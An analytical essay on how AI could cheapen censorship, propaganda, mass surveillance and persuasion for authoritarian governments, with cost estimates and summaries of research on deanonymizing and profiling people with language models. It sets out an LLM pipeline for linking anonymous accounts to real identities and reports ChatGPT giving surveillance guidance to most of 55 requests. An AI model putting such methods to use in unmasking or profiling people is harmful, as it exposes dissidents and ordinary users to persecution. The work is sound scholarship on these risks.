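The political scientist Margaret Roberts divides Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017) and the book *Censored* (2018). Fear means punishing speech, or threatening to, so that people censor themselves. Friction means making content slower, more expensive or harder to reach, for instance by blocking foreign websites that people can still open with a virtual private network (VPN). Flooding means publishing so much distracting material that people struggle to find other information or judge what to trust.

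In Roberts's account, the government aims fear mainly at journalists, activists and people with large followings, and rarely punishes ordinary users. For everyone else, it relies on friction and flooding, which make information harder to get. In surveys, only 3% to 5% of urban residents reported using a VPN. Many of those who knew they could get round the blocks but didn't said they had no reason to, did not know how or found it too much trouble. Very few said they were afraid, although frightened people may not admit it in a survey.

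The censorship tax works best when people don't notice it. Many users whose posts disappear report anger rather than fear, and people who ran into censorship in Roberts's experiments became less willing to support it. When the government suddenly blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong, users in mainland China downloaded VPNs, which also gave them access to Twitter and Wikipedia. Roberts and a co-author believe there were millions of these downloads.

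AI could make friction more selective. A keyword filter also catches a nurse's message to her sister about the hospital, whereas a language model can judge from the whole message whether it concerns the march. The ministry could then slow down only posts about the march, and only for readers likely to act on them, and reduce the delay before a reader starts looking for a way around it. Irena would see a photograph that fails to load, and Roberts thinks many people who encounter censorship mistake it for a technical fault.

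Flooding would become cheaper. Roberts and two co-authors estimate that Chinese government workers wrote about 448 million distracting posts a year, and a model could write as many with very few staff. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms still check who opens an account, but a government that supervises the platforms can have its own accounts approved. Flooding works because people's attention is limited, which the sceptics treat as a protection against persuasion. Irena's limited attention protects her from ten notes about ambulances, but it would also keep her from finding the post about Saturday if ten thousand cheerful posts about a new tram line buried it.

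AI may make up for the shortage of people to read what citizens write, but intimidation is harder to expand because a government that began threatening millions of people would make its censorship obvious to all of them.

### Propaganda that needs no believers

During his thirty-year rule of Syria, Hafiz al-Asad was officially praised as, among other things, the country's "premier pharmacist". Wedeen (2015), in *Ambiguities of Domination*, argues that most Syrians did not believe such claims, nor did the people who wrote them, but citizens acted as if they revered him. Through this cult of personality, citizens learned what they could safely say, became complicit and were isolated from one another.

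Wedeen's earlier article, *Acting "As If"* (1998), opens with a story about a soldier, M, told by his friend. A visiting officer ordered the men of M's regiment to describe their dreams from the night before. One said he had climbed a ladder of fire to kiss the leader's image in the sky. Another said he had watched the leader crush the sun and light up the earth with his own face. M said he had seen his mother as a prostitute in the officer's bedroom, and the army beat and discharged him. The officer could not check anyone's dreams and did not need to, because he could see which men were willing to play along. Wedeen interviewed more than 100 people in Syria, which is a good way to learn how the pretence worked but not how many Syrians were pretending.

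The political scientist Haifeng Huang suggests another reason to broadcast things people don't believe. When a state can fill screens every evening with a news programme that viewers ridicule, the viewers learn that the state is powerful. Huang tested this in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018) with 598 people in China. Some saw an extravagant poem in praise of Xi Jinping, some an editorial attacking a property tycoon who had criticised the government, and some a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with a widely mocked television gala. A control group saw no propaganda. Compared with the control group, the three propaganda groups combined had a worse opinion of the country and its government and were more interested in moving abroad, but they were also less willing to join a protest, by about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

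The participants were answering a survey, not deciding whether to join a street protest. Being reminded of the state's strength may also have made some of them more careful about what they told a researcher. That would still be deterrence, but a weaker form than keeping people at home.

Cheap text should weaken this signal. A poem to the leader shows strength if producing it and making everyone watch takes money and organisation. Once any student can generate a thousand such poems, only the power to make everyone watch still impresses people. Visible monitoring could replace the poems as a show of strength. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe a "panopticon bluff", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could be watching any inmate. A government exaggerates what its AI can see, and people censor themselves far beyond what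 it can actually monitor. For example, the ministry could send Irena one sentence from her own group chat, without comment, and let her tell her friends.

Some propaganda does persuade. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* reports that nationalist videos increased anti-foreign feeling, and that the effect was still there five to seven days later. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, describe propaganda moving into films, music and games, but leave open whether it wins people over. So a government that could rule without persuading anyone may still try to persuade people, and it gains something whenever it succeeds.

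### Why dissent stays hidden and then breaks out

When everyone is pretending, nobody knows how many others are. The economist Timur Kuran based a theory of revolution on this problem. In the model that Kuran (1989) presents in *Sparks and prairie fires*, people choose which side to support in public by adding up two things:

value of supporting a side = reputation + integrity

Reputation stands for the rewards and punishments a person gets for taking a side, and the rewards for supporting a side grow as more people openly support it. Integrity falls as the gap widens between what she says and what she privately thinks, a gap Kuran calls "preference falsification". The benefits of a new government do not affect her choice, because one person has almost no influence on whether the current government falls. Each person therefore has a tipping point, the apparent size of the opposition at which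 she changes sides. The more she privately dislikes the government, the lower that point is.

Ten invented colleagues at Irena's school are deciding whether to march on Saturday. One will march whatever happens. Two will march if at least two others do. The remaining seven need at least three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others respectively. As things stand, one person marches alone. But if one of the two who wanted two companions has a bad week and will settle for one, all ten will march, even though the other nine feel exactly as they did before. She joins the first marcher, the pair bring in a third colleague, the three bring in a fourth, and so on up to the tenth.

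Kuran uses the model to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from abroad, told close associates that the shah would put down the unrest. But Kuran's cases are all successful revolutions, so they cannot show how many countries with just as much hidden dissent never revolt.

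With AI, the ministry could look for the colleague who would march even if nobody else did, and have the headteacher speak to her on Thursday. Then nobody else would march, and the ministry would not need to know what the other nine thought. It could also change how many marchers people expect, by hiding the posts of those who plan to go or by telling Irena that all her colleagues are staying at home. That message would manipulate her without changing her opinion of the hospital, and her colleagues might be too cautious to correct it. So even this view leaves some room for persuasion about what other people will do.

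### Rulers who would rather be liked

In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman reject the assumption that citizens of dictatorships generally hate their rulers. They argue that many modern rulers survive by convincing the public that they are competent, and that some, such as Vladimir Putin in Russia and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, were genuinely popular for long periods. Open terror has become less common. Among dictators who lasted at least five years, 62% of those who took power in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s.

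In Guriev and Treisman's model, the public cannot tell directly whether the ruler is competent, but a small informed elite can. The ruler buys the elite's silence or censors it, and blames hard times on events outside his control. This becomes too expensive once the elite is large or the media are hard to dominate. Guriev and Treisman tested one implication with opinion polls from more than 120 countries. Graduates approved of their leaders less than other people did in authoritarian states, but more in established democracies. The authoritarian pattern remained after accounting for income, though graduates may dislike such governments for reasons other than better information.

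Guriev and Treisman agree with Roberts that censorship works best when most of the public does not notice it, and that an educated minority sees more of it. But they describe China, Roberts's main case, differently. Guriev and Treisman's summary of their book *Spin Dictators* places Xi among the "masters of hi tech repression", and according to a University of Birmingham review, the book classes him as a fear dictator. Roberts finds that fear reaches relatively few Chinese internet users. Both descriptions can be right, because Guriev and Treisman classify rulers by their main method of staying in power, while Roberts looks at what an ordinary person meets online.

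The bigger difference is whether control depends on what people believe. Friction works even on someone who dislikes the government, if they can't be bothered to install a VPN, but a spin dictator needs people to think he is competent. He would therefore want to keep AI monitoring secret, since news of it would damage his image, while a fear dictator might publicise it. Spin also has limits that AI will not remove, because people know when they have lost their jobs in a recession, and Irena will know when the hospital has closed.

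### Whether monitoring can find the cracks in time

Kuran's model suggests an objection to the whole view. A government that silences people without persuading them may look stable until just before it falls, because when people are afraid to speak, the government can't tell how much opposition it faces either.

Believers in AI monitoring can reply that the shah mostly saw what Iranians were willing to show in public. A ministry that reads private messages might notice that people across the city are angry in group chats while the streets are still calm. It could then arrest the organisers, or put off closing the hospital. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) offer some support in *AI-tocracy*. They found that unrest in Chinese localities led to more government purchases of facial-recognition AI, which reduced later unrest.

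Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* gives a good reason to doubt this reply. Censorship models learn from what people write, and people under repression stop writing what they think. Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes how Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a Chinese social media company's own model for spotting sensitive content. Yang found that the AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. Adding more posts of the same kind barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

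Given the Twitter result, the problem may be smaller for LLMs, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text, much of it from countries where people complain freely. The posts Yang studied were also public, and people say more in private chats until they learn that somebody reads them. The ministry could keep them talking by monitoring them secretly, but secret monitoring does not deter anyone.

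Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that any system that flags risky people needs a threshold. A low threshold flags innocent people, who then have a grievance, while a high one misses real opponents. Citizens also adapt, and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors. They conclude that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible, however good the AI.

A government can do great harm with an imperfect model, and a better model produces fewer false positives and false negatives. To see a revolt coming, the government doesn't need to be right about each person. It can compare the number of angry messages in a district this week with last week's, and a steady error rate will not distort the comparison. Fear will distort it, because frightened people write less, so the count may fall as the danger of revolt rises.

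A government can fail to prevent a revolt and still survive it, as Iran's did. After the protests that began in 2022, it installed AI cameras to detect women breaking the rules on covering their hair. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, women kept defying the rules, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Because the cameras were meant to detect uncovered hair rather than plans to revolt, this was a poor test of whether AI can detect a revolt early. The government stayed in power through extreme violence, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

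Such violence can backfire, but often does not. Guriev and Treisman cite a study of 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which a government's violent response to an unarmed protest killed more than 25 people. The crackdown led to further mobilisation in 30% of the cases and to defections from the security forces in 17%, so at least half had neither.

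## What it costs to watch and to persuade a whole population

Cheaper models cut the cost of watching people far more than the cost of persuading them. Working out what someone has said is mostly text processing, so its cost follows the price of tokens. Persuasion also requires getting the person's attention, and cheaper models don't lower that cost.

### What East Germany spent in people

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, was probably the largest secret police force in the world relative to population. *Staatssicherheit* (Münkel, 2015) gives a full-time staff of about 91,000 in October 1989, or about one for every 180 inhabitants. The Soviet KGB had one employee for almost 600 people.

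The Stasi had about twice as many informers as staff. The BStU, the German agency set up to keep the Stasi's files, counts 189,000 informers in 1988, so staff and informers together made up about one East German in 60. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019), a study of the lasting damage to trust, gives lower figures for the 1980s of about 85,000 staff and 142,000 informers.

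Few of these people spent their days reading or listening. The staff included passport officers and the shop assistants on the estate where the party leaders lived. Some informers only lent the Stasi a flat for secret meetings. About 2,000 employees inspected mail and about 1,000 monitored domestic calls. An internal Stasi thesis claimed that one employee could read some 800 letters a day, or one every 36 seconds over an eight-hour shift. Arno Polzin, who wrote the chapter on mail and telephones in Münkel's collection, finds that figure hard to believe.

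The Stasi's telephone department could tap at most 4,000 calls at once, and Polzin says it had far too few staff to analyse that many. If all 1,000 employees had worked the same shift, each would have had to follow four conversations at once. Every tap needed a named person or number, so the Stasi, like Irena's ministry, had to decide in advance whom to listen to.

The Stasi grew from about 16,000 employees in 1956 to more than five times that number, but after 1983 a state financial crisis allowed only slight growth. Even a government willing to employ one inhabitant in 180 could not listen to all the calls it was able to tap, which supports the claim that the need for labour limited surveillance.

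The Stasi example supports the claim only in part, because informers mostly collected information. People who feared punishment hid their opinions from officials, so the Stasi needed informers to listen in pubs and at family parties. A language model in 1985 could have read all the mail, but it would have had no record of what people said over dinner. Today a phone on the table could record those conversations.

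### What it costs to follow one person

Collecting information about people became cheap long before reading it did. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what American federal agents would spend to track one suspect's movements by different methods. The title refers to a joke by Justice Samuel Alito in *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a tracking device that police had attached to a car for 28 days. Alito wrote that eighteenth-century police could have done this only by hiding a very tiny and very patient constable in the suspect's coach.

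Bankston and Soltani price an agent's time at $50 an hour, including benefits. The table gives their estimates for 28 days of continuous tracking.

| Method | Agents on duty | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | 5 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | 2 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device fixed to the car | None after fitting | $0.36 | $240 |
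| Phone location from the network company | None | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

The beeper cut the cost by more than half, but two agents still had to drive after the suspect. GPS tracking cost far less because nobody had to stay on duty. It required about four agent-hours, two to fit the device and two to remove it, plus a $40 monthly fee.

No government could have used human agents to follow its whole population, whatever its budget. Following one suspect around the clock with five agents at a time takes 840 agent-hours a week. An FBI agent works about 50 hours a week, so each suspect would need 17 agents. Even if everyone else in the country worked as an agent, only about one person in 18 could be followed.

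Phone records have no such limit. Tracking 16.4 million people at the lowest fee in the table, $30 a month, would have cost about $5.9 billion a year. But that fee is what one company charged in 2009 to handle a request about a single customer. A government that took the whole location database at once would pay much less per person, and Bankston and Soltani point out that the cost per target approaches zero as the number of targets grows.

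These estimates leave out the cost of equipment and of reviewing the data. Reviewing one suspect's car journeys takes an afternoon, but reviewing everything a population says used to be impossible.

### What it costs to read everything people say

Suppose a government had a transcript of every word its citizens spoke. A common estimate is that a person speaks about 16,000 words a day. A fast reader, at 300 words a minute, would need 53 minutes to read one person's words from a single day, and could cover about nine people in an eight-hour day. Keeping up with 16.4 million people would take about 1.8 million readers working every day of the year, twenty times the Stasi's full-time staff.

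For a model, 16,000 words are about 21,300 tokens, or 7.8 million tokens a year. The cost of reading one person is then:

yearly cost = 7.8 million tokens × price per million tokens

The first three prices in the table are illustrative, with 10 cents standing for a small, cheap model and $10 for an expensive one. The last is a real 2023 price, based on the LessWrong post's figure of $7.20 for GPT-4 to read a day's *New York Times*.

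| Price per million tokens | One person for a year | 16.4 million people for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.78 | $13 million |
| $1 | $7.80 | $128 million |
| $10 | $78 | $1.3 billion |
| $45 (GPT-4 in 2023) | $350 | $5.7 billion |

The Stasi had a staff of 91,000. Divided among that many people, the yearly bill in the top row is $140 each, and the bill in the bottom row is about $63,000 each, roughly what it might cost to employ them in a rich country. So reading everyone's speech with a leading model in 2023 would have cost about as much as running a second Stasi. At 10 cents, it costs about as much as building a few kilometres of road.

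A government could combine two rows of the table by having the cheap model process everything and pass on the most interesting 1% to the model that costs a hundred times as much. Each model would then cost about $13 million, or $26 million in total. This only works if the cheap model selects what matters, because the expensive one processes only what is passed on.

The estimate of 16,000 words is probably too high. It comes from a 2007 study with a small sample, which *Are Women Really Not More Talkative Than Men?* (Tidwell and colleagues, 2025) set out to check. According to the newsletter klementoninvesting, the 2025 study recorded 2,197 people and found that men averaged 11,950 words a day and women 13,349. Those averages would lower every figure in the table by about a fifth. Individuals range from about 100 to more than 120,000 words a day, according to the University of Arizona's *Do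 women talk more than men?*, but the total cost depends only on the average.

Other assumptions make the table's estimates too low. The table covers only one reading of each transcript. If the ministry asks who plans to march and a month later asks who has complained about the mayor, the model may have to read everything again, though it could instead use summaries it wrote the first time. Companies also usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. If the model wrote 500 tokens of notes on each person every day, at five times the price of reading, the bill would rise by about 12%. A model that reasons at length before answering would add much more to the bill.

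Written messages cost even less to read. Irena writes and receives 300,000 words a year, which come to 400,000 tokens and cost 4 cents to process at the lowest price. If everyone sent and received as much as she does, reading the whole country's messages would cost about $660,000 a year, or less if the model read each message only once instead of separately for the sender and the recipient.

### Where falling prices lead

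The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen steeply since GPT-4 appeared, and people can now run the smallest useful models without a supplier. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) ran four small models on ordinary computers and gave them eight political personas, from a condescending far-left militant to a sarcastic far-right one. The models wrote 11,520 replies to threads on the discussion site Reddit. One of the four graded all the replies, including its own, so no human rater took part. Olejnik concludes that small groups can now automate the production of political content from start to finish.

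Someone who runs a model on their own machine pays for hardware and electricity instead of tokens. They also avoid relying on a company that could notice what they are doing and cut them off. Olejnik thinks this is one reason covert operations had mostly stayed away from the large commercial models. A ministry that runs surveillance on its own computers can likewise read Irena's messages without telling a foreign supplier that it has them.

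Olejnik's results suggest that the price of the model is ceasing to deter even a poor government or a small movement. They don't establish that a small model would pick out the right messages from a nation's conversations, which is a harder test than writing in character. He also didn't measure whether the replies persuaded anyone.

### The rest of the bill for watching

Reading may be the smallest expense, because somebody has to record and transcribe speech before a model can read it. At a conversational 150 words a minute, 16,000 words a day are nearly two hours of talk, or about 650 hours a year. If transcription cost one cent an hour, the country's bill would be about $106 million, eight times the cost of reading the transcripts with the cheapest model. Recording is harder to price. Most people carry a microphone, but a government would need control of their phones or a law that made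 companies hand over the sound. Constant recording also drains batteries and uses data, which people might notice.

Storing speech costs little once it has been transcribed. At six characters a word, a year of one person's speech takes up 35 megabytes, and a year of the whole country's speech fits on about 30 large hard drives. Keeping the audio would take far more space, so a government would have to choose which recordings to keep as possible evidence.

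The largest cost is likely to be paying people to act on what the model finds. Suppose it flags one inhabitant in 1,000 each week and an officer needs a full day to look into each case. That makes 16,400 cases a week, enough to occupy about 3,300 officers. At $30,000 each, they would cost the ministry $98 million a year, nearly eight times what it pays for reading at the lowest price. If the model flags one person in 100, the ministry needs 33,000 officers, more than a third of the Stasi's staff. The number of false alarms would depend on the model's accuracy, but the ministry would have to pay officers to investigate those cases too.

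A cheaper model lets a government monitor more people, but the number it can visit still depends on how many officers it has. It can save on officers by letting the model act alone, for instance to freeze a benefit or slow down an account. It can also look only at the hundred most worrying cases each week and leave everyone else unsure whether they will be visited.

### What one persuaded person costs

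The cost of persuasion depends on three numbers:

cost per persuaded person = (cost of exposure + cost of the model) / effect

The cost of exposure is the money spent to get the message to one person, and the effect is the share of those people whose answer it changes. Suppose it costs $3 to get someone into a conversation with a chatbot and 10 cents to run the model, and the effect is 5 percentage points. A hundred conversations then cost $310 and persuade five people, or $62 per person persuaded.

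If the price of the model falls tenfold, to one cent, the cost per persuaded person falls to about $60. A free model would save only 20 cents more. Halving the cost of exposure would cut the cost per persuaded person to $32, and doubling the effect would cut it to $31, so a campaign manager would save more by reaching people more cheaply or persuading more of them than by finding a cheaper model.

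The same fall in prices would reduce the cost of surveillance far more than the cost of persuasion. In a country of 16.4 million people, reading everyone's speech would cost $1.3 million a year instead of $13 million. Holding a single conversation with each inhabitant would still cost $49 million, down from $51 million, because most of the money would go to paying participants $3 each, and a government might not find that many willing people at that price.

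### What a chatbot costs beside an advertisement

Chen and colleagues applied this formula using real numbers, taking the effect from their two experiments, which had more than 10,400 participants altogether. The second experiment compared chatbots running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender people's use of toilets and the minimum wage. On the minimum wage, the chatbots argued the conservative side. Across the three issues combined, the chatbots were no more persuasive than the advertisements, and slightly less persuasive on one of the two measures.

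To find the cost of exposure, the researchers recruited people in three ways:

- They spent about $200 on Meta advertisements that invited people to chat, and got 55 conversations. Each cost $3.68, including the model.
- They repeated the invitation with an offer of a dollar for taking part. This produced 102 conversations at $2.64 each.
- They estimated that a campaign could recruit people through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay, for about $2.39 a conversation.

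They divided these costs by 5 percentage points, roughly the effect that remained after five weeks in the first experiment, and got $74, $53 and $48 per persuaded voter. The model cost about 5 cents per conversation, so making it free would have saved only about $1 per persuaded voter.

Ordinary advertising cost an estimated $100 per person persuaded. Showing a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip cost about 5 cents a viewer at 2024 election prices. People pay less attention to advertisements at home than in an experiment, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the experimental effect would remain in real life. The guesses ran from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, because advertising in real campaigns often has very small effects and experts tend to overrate persuasion. That left an effect of 0.05 percentage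 points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 viewers, who cost $100 to reach at 5 cents each.

The chatbot's advantage depends heavily on that choice. At the median guess of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Even at 3% it would cost about $33, less than any of the chatbot estimates. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the chatbots would keep their full effect outside the experiment, although they found that people recruited through Meta engaged less than those recruited through Prolific. They acknowledge both assumptions. It is safer to conclude that the two methods may cost similar amounts, or that advertising may be much cheaper, than to conclude that chatbots are already cheaper.

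The researchers judged advertising easier to expand. YouTube estimated that a month's campaign could reach 42 million people, which the researchers calculated would win 21,000 votes. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would win only 5,500 votes. Meta has a far larger audience, but very few people who saw the paid invitation accepted it.

The gap on Meta looks smaller than this in their own figures. For every million people who see it, the YouTube advertisement wins about 500 votes and the invitation to talk to a chatbot wins about 440. The few people who accept the invitation are much easier to persuade than those who watch the advertisement. But if advertisements keep 14% of their effect instead of 1%, the advertisement wins about 7,000 votes per million viewers, far more than the chatbot.

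The price also depends on how long the effect must last. In the first experiment, support was about 13 points higher immediately after the conversation. Dividing by 13 points instead of 5 lowers the cost to between $18 and $28 per person. This figure applies if Irena's ministry wants people to approve of the closure on the day of the march, though someone who has changed her mind about the hospital may still go to support her colleagues.

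### When the audience costs nothing extra

All these estimates assume that the persuader has to buy attention from someone else. A company that owns a feed can show its users a political message without paying for advertising, though it gives up whatever another advertiser would have paid for the space. At the prices Chen and colleagues used, that is about 5 cents for each person who would otherwise have watched a video advertisement.

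A company whose chatbot people already use has an even larger advantage. If exposure costs it nothing, the only cost left in the formula is the model. At 5 cents a conversation and an effect of 5 points, a persuaded person costs $1, and a tenfold fall in the model's price cuts that to 10 cents. The price of models matters to persuasion only in this case, because otherwise exposure is the larger cost.

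The ministry could then afford to discuss the hospital closure with all 16.4 million inhabitants, for $820,000. But they would have to bring it up themselves, or tolerate a chatbot that did so when they asked about something else. If one inhabitant in 100 asked about it, the ministry would hold 164,000 conversations for about $8,200 and persuade about 8,200 people.

Getting people to use the chatbot also costs money. A government that builds its own must either make it good enough at tasks like homework and tax forms that people choose it, or block the alternatives. Pressuring a company that already has the users may be cheaper, and the company then bears most of the cost of reaching them.

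## How well AI can identify and profile people

A government that can afford to read everything its citizens write still has to work out who wrote it and what it reveals about them. According to Just Security, older tools such as FALCON-SA, which the American immigration agency ICE has used, mostly needed a shared name or phone number to link two records.

Researchers have long known how to match some anonymous records to public ones. In 2006 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on the film site IMDb by looking for people who had rated the same films similarly. Their method needed a table of ratings on each side, so it would not work on ordinary writing, such as an angry post about a hospital.

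An LLM can look for clues to an anonymous writer's identity in the text of their posts. Suppose Irena writes on a cooking forum under an invented name. Over two years she mentions feeding 300 children, a tram depot outside her window and a mother on heart tablets. Together, these details may fit only one person in the city. If she always misspells the same word, that may help identify her too. The ministry can also use an LLM to search for people by trait, such as everyone who is angry about the hospital and has organised something before.

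### Finding the person behind an account

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify the person. The agent named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each search cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours.

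The researchers then built a method for searching large collections of accounts. They started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, in four steps:

1. A model summarises each account's posts as a short biography.
2. A program turns each biography into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together. It picks the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
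3. A model chooses the likeliest of the 100, or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. The stronger model says how confident it is, and the researchers discard every match below a threshold.

With the threshold set so that 99% of accepted matches were correct, the method identified 45.1% of the people, compared with 0.1% for a version of the Netflix method. Most of the gain came from having models compare the candidates, since the embeddings alone identified only 4.4%.

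These people had published the link themselves, so they had probably revealed more than a careful dissident would. The method did much worse with less information. In another test, it had to match Reddit users' comments in a large film forum with their comments in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. At the same 99% standard, it found 2.8% of them. At a looser standard of 90%, it found 3.1% of the users who mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more. Someone who posts for years under one false name is therefore much easier to find than someone who posts only once.

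### Naming people in redacted interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used LLMs with web search to match the projects that scientists described to their published papers, and identified 6 of 24. Lermen and colleagues later identified 9 of 33, and made two further matches that looked wrong.

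Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish accounts of their work under their own names. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 identifications across all 1,250 interviews, including cases that narrowed the speaker down to a small group, such as one paper's co-authors. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, found 43, or 3.4%. Neither team had a list of the speakers' names, so both judged the matches by the evidence.

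To test models against known answers, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described their lives and work on a Reddit forum under their own names. They tried 15 combinations of models and settings, and the five best combinations identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three of the models could identify 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. Blocking a model's access to the web would therefore protect some people but not all.

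Masking names, places and similar details gave little protection. The researchers used standard software to mask them in 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, and at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting the models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. The unmasked interviews also give an idea of how fast models are improving. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the speakers, while GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95%.

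The 3.4% is probably a better guide to Irena's chances than the 48%, because she has published no papers and answered no questions on Reddit. But these experiments compared people's words with public web pages. Her ministry also has employment records, medical files and school registers, so it could look up which cooks have a mother with heart disease.

### Inferring what people have not said

A model can also profile people without naming them. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that an LLM could infer traits such as location, income and education from a person's ordinary posts. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compares that direct method with one that also records the posts behind each guess. In tests on invented users, covering eight traits including age, income, occupation and place of birth, the new method was right 86.7% of the time and the direct method 88.7%.

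They also tested real comments by 208 Reddit users, but only for age and sex. Their method got age right for 80.8% of them and sex for 88.5%. An age guess counted as right if it gave a range that included the true age. Most of the evidence came from very few posts, typically about 3% of what the person had written. Irena could remove much of the risk by deleting those posts, but she would have to know which ones they were, and the ministry might already have copies.

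Political views are harder to infer, though people reveal them where they don't expect to. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether users were Republicans or Democrats. They scored its answers using F1, which penalises both missed cases and wrong guesses. Random guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect answers 1.

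GPT-4o tried to guess the party of 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated theirs on the site. It scored 0.685 using their arguments on subjects other than politics, and 0.742 using only those on religion. Among about 2,000 Reddit users, it scored 0.606 using a person's comments in a single non-political forum. Combining its most confident guesses across many forums raised the score to 0.799. The most revealing words included "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" as well as "abortion" and "taxes".

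The general population would be harder to sort. Lee and colleagues chose the Reddit users because they were popular in strongly partisan forums, and the model had only two possible answers. Many people support no party or barely think about politics, and a model that has to pick a side will misclassify them.

AI profiles people less accurately when the evidence about them is weaker. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tried to infer people's traits from the ads websites showed them. The model chose the right party for 41.6% of people and the right age bracket for 41.2%, about twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common bracket. It predicted income poorly. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that models inferred gender more reliably than other traits from X accounts. They were least accurate on political orientation in its sample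 of real users.

A ministry choosing which message to send can tolerate error rates like these. It also doesn't need much expertise to begin surveillance. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) found that ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on surveillance in response to 33 of 55 plainly worded requests.

### Searching video in ordinary words

Cameras used to record more than anybody could watch. Software could pick out cars, faces or guns, but only after developers had trained it on many pictures of each. Newer programs, called vision language models, learn from images and text. Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, explains that such a model might recognise a zebra without having seen one, because its training text describes a zebra as looking like a horse with stripes. Stanley puts the price of analysis at roughly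 10 cents per hour of video. At that rate, analysing round-the-clock footage from Moscow's nearly 300,000 street cameras would cost about $260 million a year.

Police officers and spies can now search video footage by typing a description of what they are looking for. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), a report from the Financial Times, gives examples such as two men handing over a bag, or a person who changes clothes several times in a day. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) considers the interesting development to be the ability to ask questions about footage in ordinary language and get answers. If Irena's ministry has cameras near the school, it could ask who carried rolled-up banners on Friday, without knowing any names.

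Israeli intelligence searched footage from Tehran's traffic cameras in this way before the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February 2026. It also had human sources and other intelligence, so it is unclear how much the video search contributed. The co-founder of a company that sells such systems told the Financial Times that AI had cut this kind of work from days to minutes within a year.

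The method fails when people avoid cameras or cover themselves. Israel searched for the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar for a year, partly by trying to recognise his walk, and then killed him in what its military called a chance encounter. He was wearing goggles and a scarf, and the drone that filmed his last moments failed to identify him. Finding one man who knows an army is hunting him is harder than identifying people in a crowd who don't expect a government to be looking for them.

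American police use similar searches for everyday work. According to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, police have searched Flock Safety's cameras for people by description, such as "person on skateboard", at least hundreds of times. Some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* (2026), which draws on a WIRED investigation, describes a newer Flock tool. Fourteen of its ready-made searches need no number plate, name or physical description. An officer enters a place, a period and a pattern of behaviour, and the tool returns people or vehicles that fit. Flock says the tool is still in development with a small group of police partners.

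### A thousand targets among ten million people

Even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are planning sabotage. The ministry's model flags 99% of them, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

correct flags = 1,000 × 99% = 990

wrong flags = 9,999,000 × 1% = 99,990

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, because innocent people outnumber saboteurs by almost 10,000 to one. Hussain and Vincent mention a real program, SKYNET, in which the US National Security Agency used the phone records of 55 million people to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would have flagged about 550,000 innocent people.

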